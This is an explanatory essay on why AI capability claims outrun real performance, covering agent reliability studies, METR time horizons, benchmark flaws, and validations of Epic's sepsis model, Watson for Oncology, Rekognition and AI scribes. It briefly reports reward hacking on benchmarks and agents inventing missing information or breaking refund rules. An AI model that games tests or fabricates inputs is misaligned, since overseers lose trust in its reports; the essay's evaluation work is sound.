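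An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. Using only five runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. The agent would solve some tasks all five times by luck, and its measured score would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The published scores are probably a little too high for this reason.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in 2026.

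Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three properties, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The score excludes safety because a rare disaster would hardly change an average. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely.

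The inconsistency is more surprising because the researchers turned off the main source of randomness where they could. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Remaining variation can come from tiny rounding differences that depend on what else the provider's computers are processing. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

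Calibration improved noticeably. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores can't help an office decide which cases to send to a person. For that, the agent needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which is called discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

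Most models handled broken tools well but, like New York's chatbot, remained sensitive to changes in wording. The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a problem in an airline's refund agent.

The study's τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task is worth almost four percentage points. The researchers used one set of supporting software per benchmark, and the same models might behave more consistently with better software. They also set the temperature to zero, which probably made the agents look more consistent than they would in normal use. The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, came out too late to be included. The study is decent evidence that consistency lagged behind accuracy up to mid-2026, but its scores are not a sound basis for predicting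 how often an agent will fail at a particular company.

### Won't better models become reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving a model's accuracy won't necessarily make it reliable. They say that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. Under the consistency formula, an agent that averages 80% can score as low as 0.36, but one that averages 95% can't score below 0.81, and one that averages 99% can't score below 0.96. So on a routine job where models already succeed 99% of the time, improvements in capability have already produced most of the consistency.

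Higher accuracy may not make an agent's failures in use rarer or less severe. People give better agents harder jobs, so the error rate in use may stay the same. Accuracy also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. An agent could complete 99 jobs and delete the production database on the hundredth. It could also complete a job while breaking a rule, for example by changing the right customer's booking without checking who was asking. That job would count as a success in an accuracy score, even though skipping the check could let someone else change the customer's booking.

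### What METR's 27 hours means

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, which sounds closer to real work than a percentage score does. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

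*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

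An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is as likely to fail as to succeed at tasks that take a person 27 hours. The figure does not mean that the agent can reliably do any job up to that length, though the headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, encourages that reading by leaving out the success rate. A company that gives the agent ten 27-hour tasks should expect about five to succeed, and will have to check the work to find out which ones did.

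The 27 hours are also a person's time, not the agent's. Agents usually finish much faster, so the figure doesn't measure how long an agent can safely run unattended. And the person is somebody new to the project, like a freelancer, who would take longer than an employee who knows the code.

The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, one of the original paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The author also warned that an X-hour horizon doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours, because some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

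### Asking for 80% instead of 50%

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The 80% horizon was therefore a little under a fifth of the 50% one. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours.

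Five hours is a rough estimate, because the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons differs between models and depends on which curve is used. In March, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Changes that large would lower the 50% horizon from 27 hours to about 18 and raise the 80% horizon from five hours to about 10.

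Extending the curve to higher success rates is unreliable. GPT-5's two figures would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, which is almost certainly too low, since even early 2025 models completed nearly every task that took a person less than four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimated in its January note that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%.

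The 50% horizons are imprecise too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks at the time to narrow it down. Experts who follow these measurements can also underestimate AI. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, and the November figure has already passed 24 hours.

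The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

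A doubled time horizon doesn't mean that a model is twice as good, although Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's trend that way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

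### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

All these measurements assume that the benchmark marks answers correctly, but some benchmarks don't. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Some had the wrong answer in the key, and others had ambiguous instructions.

These errors made the agents look worse than they were. Accuracy rose for all the models once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. Calibration also improved for many of them, because an agent that is 95% sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, so bad marking doesn't explain why agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

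Other flaws raise scores. Coding benchmarks usually accept any program that passes a set of tests, so a wrong program can count as correct if the tests are too easy. An agent can also exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking before they publish a result.

A model may also have seen the questions during training. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 20 out of 100 questions and can solve 75% of the rest. It scores 80% on the test but will solve only 75% of the new problems a company gives it. The gap grows with the number of leaked questions, which outsiders usually can't count. Albayaydh and colleagues list several studies that found leaked questions or solutions in benchmarks. An agent with web access may be able to look up answers it hasn't memorised.

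Keeping the questions secret helps, and METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. But secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers train models on huge numbers of tasks that a computer can mark. METR's January note points out that any benchmark a computer can mark will resemble that training, and so will tend to overstate how well models do at real work.

### Tests are tidier than work

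Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, but customers leave things out. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark, NoisyToolBench, in which models often made up a plausible value for missing information instead of asking for it. An agent that does well on complete requests could still guess a customer's travel date if the request leaves it out.

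METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result rather than whether it passed automatic tests. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful.

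OpenAI's figures on its own research show that a system can be capable of a type of task without doing it reliably. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that last a few days. Two months later, OpenAI published success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

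The September announcement and the November figures can both be true. An agent that sometimes finishes a task that takes several days is capable of such work, even if it fails half of the tasks that take an afternoon. Completing 46% of those shorter tasks unaided is remarkable for software that in early 2025 could manage about an hour's work half the time, but at that rate a company still has to check the results.

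*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data of this kind with time horizons projected from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam's horizons come from a general index of benchmark scores, so part of the difference may be an error in the projection. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete, which especially lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even if Naam's ratio were five times too high, the benchmark-based horizon would still be more than six times as long as OpenAI's.

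The best current models have the same trouble with everyday office tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That standard is demanding, and a draft that falls short of it can still save an employee hours, as long as the employee knows it is a draft.

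Averaging several benchmarks into one index can also mislead buyers, who usually need a system for one kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, so a software company that chose by overall score would have bought the model that did worse on software.

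## How are capability claims made, and why do they inflate?

Epoch reported both scores, so a careful software company could have found the one it needed. Buyers often don't have that much information. A capability claim usually starts as a test result that depends on certain conditions, such as which cases counted, how testers set up the system and how much people helped it. The sales page includes the number but omits most of the conditions, and a manager then bases a plan on that number.

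### Five minutes per visit

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved clinicians an average of five minutes per visit. A clinic could easily conclude that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would gain 100 minutes, and plan several more appointments.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares the claim with independent research. A randomised trial at UCLA assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to DAX, Nabla (a rival scribe) or no scribe, with about 24,000 visits in each group. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those without a scribe. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

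Those percentages cover all visits, but the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of them, and roughly 15% of the doctors never used theirs. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it cut note-writing time by around 30% when doctors did use it. That is a real benefit, but in two other studies that Lobentanzer reviews, doctors spent just over five minutes on a note to begin with, so 30% is about a minute and a half. Saving five minutes on the note alone would have meant eliminating almost all of the time they spent writing it.

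Microsoft's figure may include time saved on parts of the visit other than the note, and it may be right for some doctors, since those who are slow at paperwork gain the most. One of the two studies followed 99 clinicians and found that DAX saved about 46 seconds per patient. Over 20 patients, that is about 15 minutes a day, compared with 100 by Microsoft's figure. The clinicians also spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work may have moved to the evening.

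A single average doesn't show how often doctors will use the AI scribe, which doctors will benefit, or how long they will spend correcting its drafts. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported occasional clinically significant errors, so someone has to read every note.

A vendor can honestly report an inflated figure if it asks customers how much time its product saves them. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% believed their AI scribe had reduced their documentation time, but these beliefs were unrelated overall to the measured change. In a METR trial of early-2025 coding tools, 16 experienced developers also misjudged the effect. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Coding tools are far better now, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at judging the time they save.

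### A sepsis score that depended on the clock

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that plays a part in about a third of US hospital deaths, and treating it early saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

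Epic reported that the model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. This was an external validation, a test on data or sites the developer didn't use or choose. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

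Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model and had picked a low threshold, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the threshold they used, 6, is within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, which compares patients' scores without using one. Epic's better argument was that the model had flagged 183 sepsis patients whom doctors hadn't treated in time. An alert might have saved some of them, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

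The two AUROC figures differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

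In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) took the model's scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital and changed only which scores they counted, to measure how much that choice matters.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
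| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the stage when an alert would help most, and there the model did no better than chance. Some of the drop may come from how little anyone knows about a patient that early, but hospitals buy early warning systems for use at that stage.

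### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 with a different algorithm, which hospitals could retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. This time Epic's claim held up, as Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 and the researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84.

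A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when few patients have the disease. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the new version flagged didn't have sepsis. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count wasn't back yet, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the test, depending on the health system. The rule is reasonable because Epic's own tests had found those scores unreliable, but a buyer who hears only the AUROC won't learn that the model gives no useful warning for those patients before their sepsis begins.

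The new version's score also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it at a Massachusetts hospital group and found an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. The mix of patients mattered even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and these visits raise the overall AUROC because it is easy to score a patient with a sprained ankle, for example, lower than one with sepsis.

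Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even wider range at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, which is the usual method, and 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for a while after an alarm to spare staff. When they simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

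Dutta and colleagues retrained the model on their own patients and got 0.84 when they assessed individual scores over the same eight hours. The Boston hospitals hadn't retrained it, so 0.62 is probably too pessimistic for a hospital that does.

### How often did Watson agree with doctors?

IBM's Watson for Oncology was trained at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to suggest cancer treatments. In 2017 IBM wrote that Watson agreed with expert doctors around the world "in the vast majority of cases". Watson's best result came from the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore, where it matched the doctors' recommendations for 96% of lung cancer patients. Lobentanzer contrasts this with a Korean study that found 48.9% agreement.

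The Korean patients had colon cancer, for which IBM reported a Manipal figure of 81% in the same post, so the contrast is smaller than it looks.

The agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. Watson sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*). The 48.9% counts only cases where the doctors' choice was "Recommended". Including "For consideration" raises agreement to 65.8%. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counted both categories across nine studies. If Manipal did the same, the fair comparison is 81% with 65.8%, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 47.

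Watson for Oncology's agreement with doctors varied a lot between hospitals, even within one country. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, found 66.9% for 175 patients at another Chinese hospital. For stomach cancer in South Korea, agreement was 49%, according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. IBM attributed this to different treatment guidelines, which may well be right, but a Korean hospital would be buying the system to use under Korean guidelines.

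Watson's agreement rate also depended on when the doctors gave their opinion. In an earlier Manipal study, Watson's recommendations matched 73% of the decisions that the hospital's specialists had made two years before. After the specialists reviewed the same cases in light of newer research, IBM reported 90% agreement. The second review was legitimate because medical knowledge had changed, and IBM published both figures. But a buyer who saw only the 90% figure would not know that the cases had been reviewed again.

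None of these figures measures whether Watson's advice was good. pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* pointed out at the time that the studies didn't suggest Watson could improve decisions. When Watson and the doctors disagreed, either could have been wrong, or the patient may not have been able to afford the treatment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* mentions a Chinese review in which money was the main reason for disagreement. Raji and colleagues give more direct evidence of trouble. They write that IBM used invented patients for some of its cancer data, which led to "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations.

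### A setting in the manual

Amazon's Rekognition compares photos of faces and gives each pair a confidence score. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold, which the customer can change. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones.

In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default confidence threshold of 80%, it wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour. Amazon responded that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%.

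Raji and colleagues found that Amazon had promoted Rekognition with thresholds of 80% or 85%, while the advice to raise them was "buried in manuals" that users didn't read. At least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the default. Raji had published critical tests of Rekognition herself, so she wasn't a neutral observer, but this criticism doesn't depend on her tests. Rekognition may have worked well at 99%, but that would have been little help to a police force running it at 80%. Amazon could have solved the problem by making its recommended setting the default for police.

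The size of the database is another condition that is easily left out of an accuracy claim. Suppose one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match. A seller could truthfully call that 99.999% accurate. But if police search for an innocent person in a database of 50,000 mugshots of other people, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%.

### What buyers can't see

A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can find out whether that patient has sepsis. Counting the cases the model missed is much harder, because they produce no alert and somebody has to check thousands of records against a consistent definition. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Outsiders have even less information. Epic's documents about its models are open only to institutions with access, and the researchers' source for the new version's AUROC was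 a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic.

If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, a vendor that honestly advertises 0.65 will lose customers to a rival that advertises 0.83, even if the rival's product is no better. Raji and colleagues quote a venture capitalist who thought IBM excelled at selling to "people who have asymmetrically less knowledge". Investors face a similar problem. They invested heavily in ScaleFactor, the accounting start-up whose software relied on human accountants.

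This explanation of why bold claims are rewarded is plausible, but the four cases only partly support it. Epic's customers already used its records software, so it presumably had less need than a start-up to impress them with a high figure, yet its figure was still too high for most of the hospitals that checked. Doctors could watch their scribes at work every day and still misjudged how much time the scribes saved.

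### The best result travels furthest

Suppose ten hospitals each test a system on 100 patients, and its true accuracy is 80% at all of them. By chance alone, the best of the ten results will average about 86%. A vendor that advertises the best result is quoting a real study, but most customers will get worse results. The effect is larger when hospitals really differ, as they did with Watson. Watson's best-known figure, 96%, was the highest of Manipal's three results for lung, colon and rectal cancer.

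Epic's other models can help show whether its figures were too high in general. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 22 independent studies.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
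| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, to plan end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five independent figures are lower than Epic's, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gaps vary too much for a general habit of exaggeration to explain them well. If Epic routinely inflated its results, its figure for the first model would be unlikely to fall within 0.01 of the independent one. Models also tend to do best at the hospitals that supplied their training data, so a developer that tests at a few familiar sites can get flattering results even if it reports all of them.

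Patel and colleagues suspect that unfavourable studies are less likely to be published, in which case the true figures would be even lower. But publication bias could also have made the published figures too low, since a famous product that fails makes a more interesting paper than one that works as advertised.

### What "accurate" means

Explaining a technical measure in plain English can inflate a capability claim. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a press article about the study by Kamran and colleagues, restated the AUROC of 0.87 as a claim that the AI could correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time. The model actually caught 79% of sepsis cases, and 84% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The university had no reason to flatter Epic, but its writers made the model sound better than it was while trying to simplify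 the measure, as a salesperson might.

Comparisons with people can be just as misleading. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans. Raji and colleagues recount how other researchers soon found that this wasn't true when they judged whole documents instead of separate sentences, or compared the software with expert translators. As with LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" citations, a narrower claim would have been easier to defend but harder to sell.

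### Savings that a manager has already promised

Inflated expectations come from expert forecasts as well as from vendors. Before METR's trial, 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts predicted how much AI would speed up the developers. Both groups' averages were close to 40%, well above what the developers expected.

Once managers have promised savings based on such expectations, a disappointing result embarrasses them as well as the vendor. Commonwealth Bank announced 45 redundancies within two months of introducing its voice bot. Raji and colleagues describe an Indiana governor who had signed a $1.4 billion contract to automate welfare decisions and stuck with the system although application denials rose by 54%. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

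It is hard to say how much this contributed to the four main cases, because the studies of Epic, Watson, the scribes and Rekognition don't record what managers had promised. The scribe claim is the most likely candidate, since minutes per visit go directly into a budget. Lobentanzer suggests that organisations write down in advance the benefit they expect, subtract the time people will spend checking, and later measure the result in the same units, which makes it harder for managers to redefine success afterwards.

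### Hospitals the developer never saw

The cause of inflated claims with the best evidence is ignorance of the conditions in which a system will be used. Epic built its first sepsis model with data from three health care organisations. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In one group of nine hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so no single advertised figure could have been accurate for all of them.

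The second version has the same problem with thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. If the first health system had used a threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases with the same software.

Epic's claims became more accurate once hospitals could retrain the model on their own patients' data, which fits this explanation. But Epic changed the algorithm and fixed other problems at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to retraining alone.

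### Lies and honest mistakes

Asking what the seller knew when it made a claim helps separate lies from mistakes. ScaleFactor's managers must have known that people were doing much of the accounting. Epic's case is very different. Singh, whose team produced the damaging 0.63, thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, but he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

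Rekognition is somewhere in between. Raji and colleagues class it as misrepresentation, which they describe as selling a product for a purpose the seller knows it can't reliably serve. Amazon clearly thought 80% was too low for police work by the time it answered the ACLU, but Raji and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish whether the people who wrote the promotional material knew that too.

An honest claim can also become misleading if the vendor keeps repeating it after good evidence against it appears. Patients and suspects suffer the same harm whether or not the vendor is lying, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent that harm. Regulators can punish lies, but doing so would have done little about the sepsis model, because Epic could defend its number.

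### When the claim is too modest

Some claims turn out to be too low. At two of the four health systems, Epic's second sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.90 or more, above the top of Epic's own range, 0.86. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers with the tool finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated the gain at only about 35%. A buyer who assumes every claim is inflated will sometimes reject a product that would have done better than promised.

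Poor results can also become outdated when a product changes. The 0.63 that people still quote measures how Epic's first sepsis model performed on patients from 2018 and 2019. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that when Patel and colleagues published their unflattering averages, Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. Epic was right, and a hospital would be making a mistake if it rejected the new sepsis model because of the old one's results.

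But the reply doesn't help hospitals that haven't upgraded. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the first.

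## Why do people go on trusting systems that fail, and why does human review miss the errors?

An organisation may buy a system because of an advertised figure, but the staff who use it every day could find out for themselves how well it works, and often they don't. Programmers and doctors have misjudged how AI tools were affecting their work even after weeks of use, and reviewers whose job is to catch errors have missed them. This is partly because people can try a system on only a few tasks and have to guess about the rest.

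### Guessing from a few answers

People often judge each other's abilities from small samples. Someone who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add fractions, because people learn the easy material first. A language model doesn't learn in that order, so it can succeed at a hard task and fail at one that looks easier.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how users' assumptions about what a model can do can make a better model worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while a second does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus will probably give it single-variable problems too. If the user asks ten questions of each type, the second model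 gets 20 out of 30 right. The first model's user soon learns to ask it only arithmetic, and it gets 10 out of 10.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed respondents how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimates. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimates, but when they did, they could be badly wrong. Respondents who saw a model correctly track football players swapping positions became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the first problem but got the second wrong.

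The researchers then trained a small language model to predict how people would revise their expectations, and used its predictions to compare eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, but worst if they required 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

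That second result is weaker than it sounds, because the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, and with 500 sampled pairs of questions the gap could be chance. More importantly, the scores at that setting depend almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and they imply that people would have given each of the eight models a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The models are old, but users still can't tell which questions a newer one will get wrong.

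People also seem to predict what an AI system will do by assuming it is like them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

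A user who can't predict where a model will fail might still recognise a bad answer when they see one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using multiple-choice and trivia questions. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

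They measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same statistic as the sepsis studies, on which a coin toss scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' confidence scored about 0.6. The participants were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. This is a problem because a model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. A specialist reviewing routine work should do better, since most participants weren't experts and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models. But people often ask a chatbot because they aren't experts themselves.

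### The developers who thought they were faster

Expert programmers can misjudge how AI affects their work, even though they can run the code to see whether it works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 of them did.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

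For a task that takes two hours without AI, their average forecast works out to about 91 minutes with AI. The measured result works out to about 143 minutes, and their estimate after the study works out to 96 minutes.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which nobody saw directly because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some found the work less effortful, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

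The developers also had plenty of evidence that the tool was unreliable. Becker and colleagues report that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Seeing these individual failures didn't correct their belief about the tool's overall effect.

The trial's estimate of a 19% slowdown is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It applies to experts working on large projects they knew extremely well, and a newcomer to the same code might have saved time. The gap between what the participants believed and what the trial measured is harder to explain away, though it comes from the same 16 people.

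### What changed by 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero.

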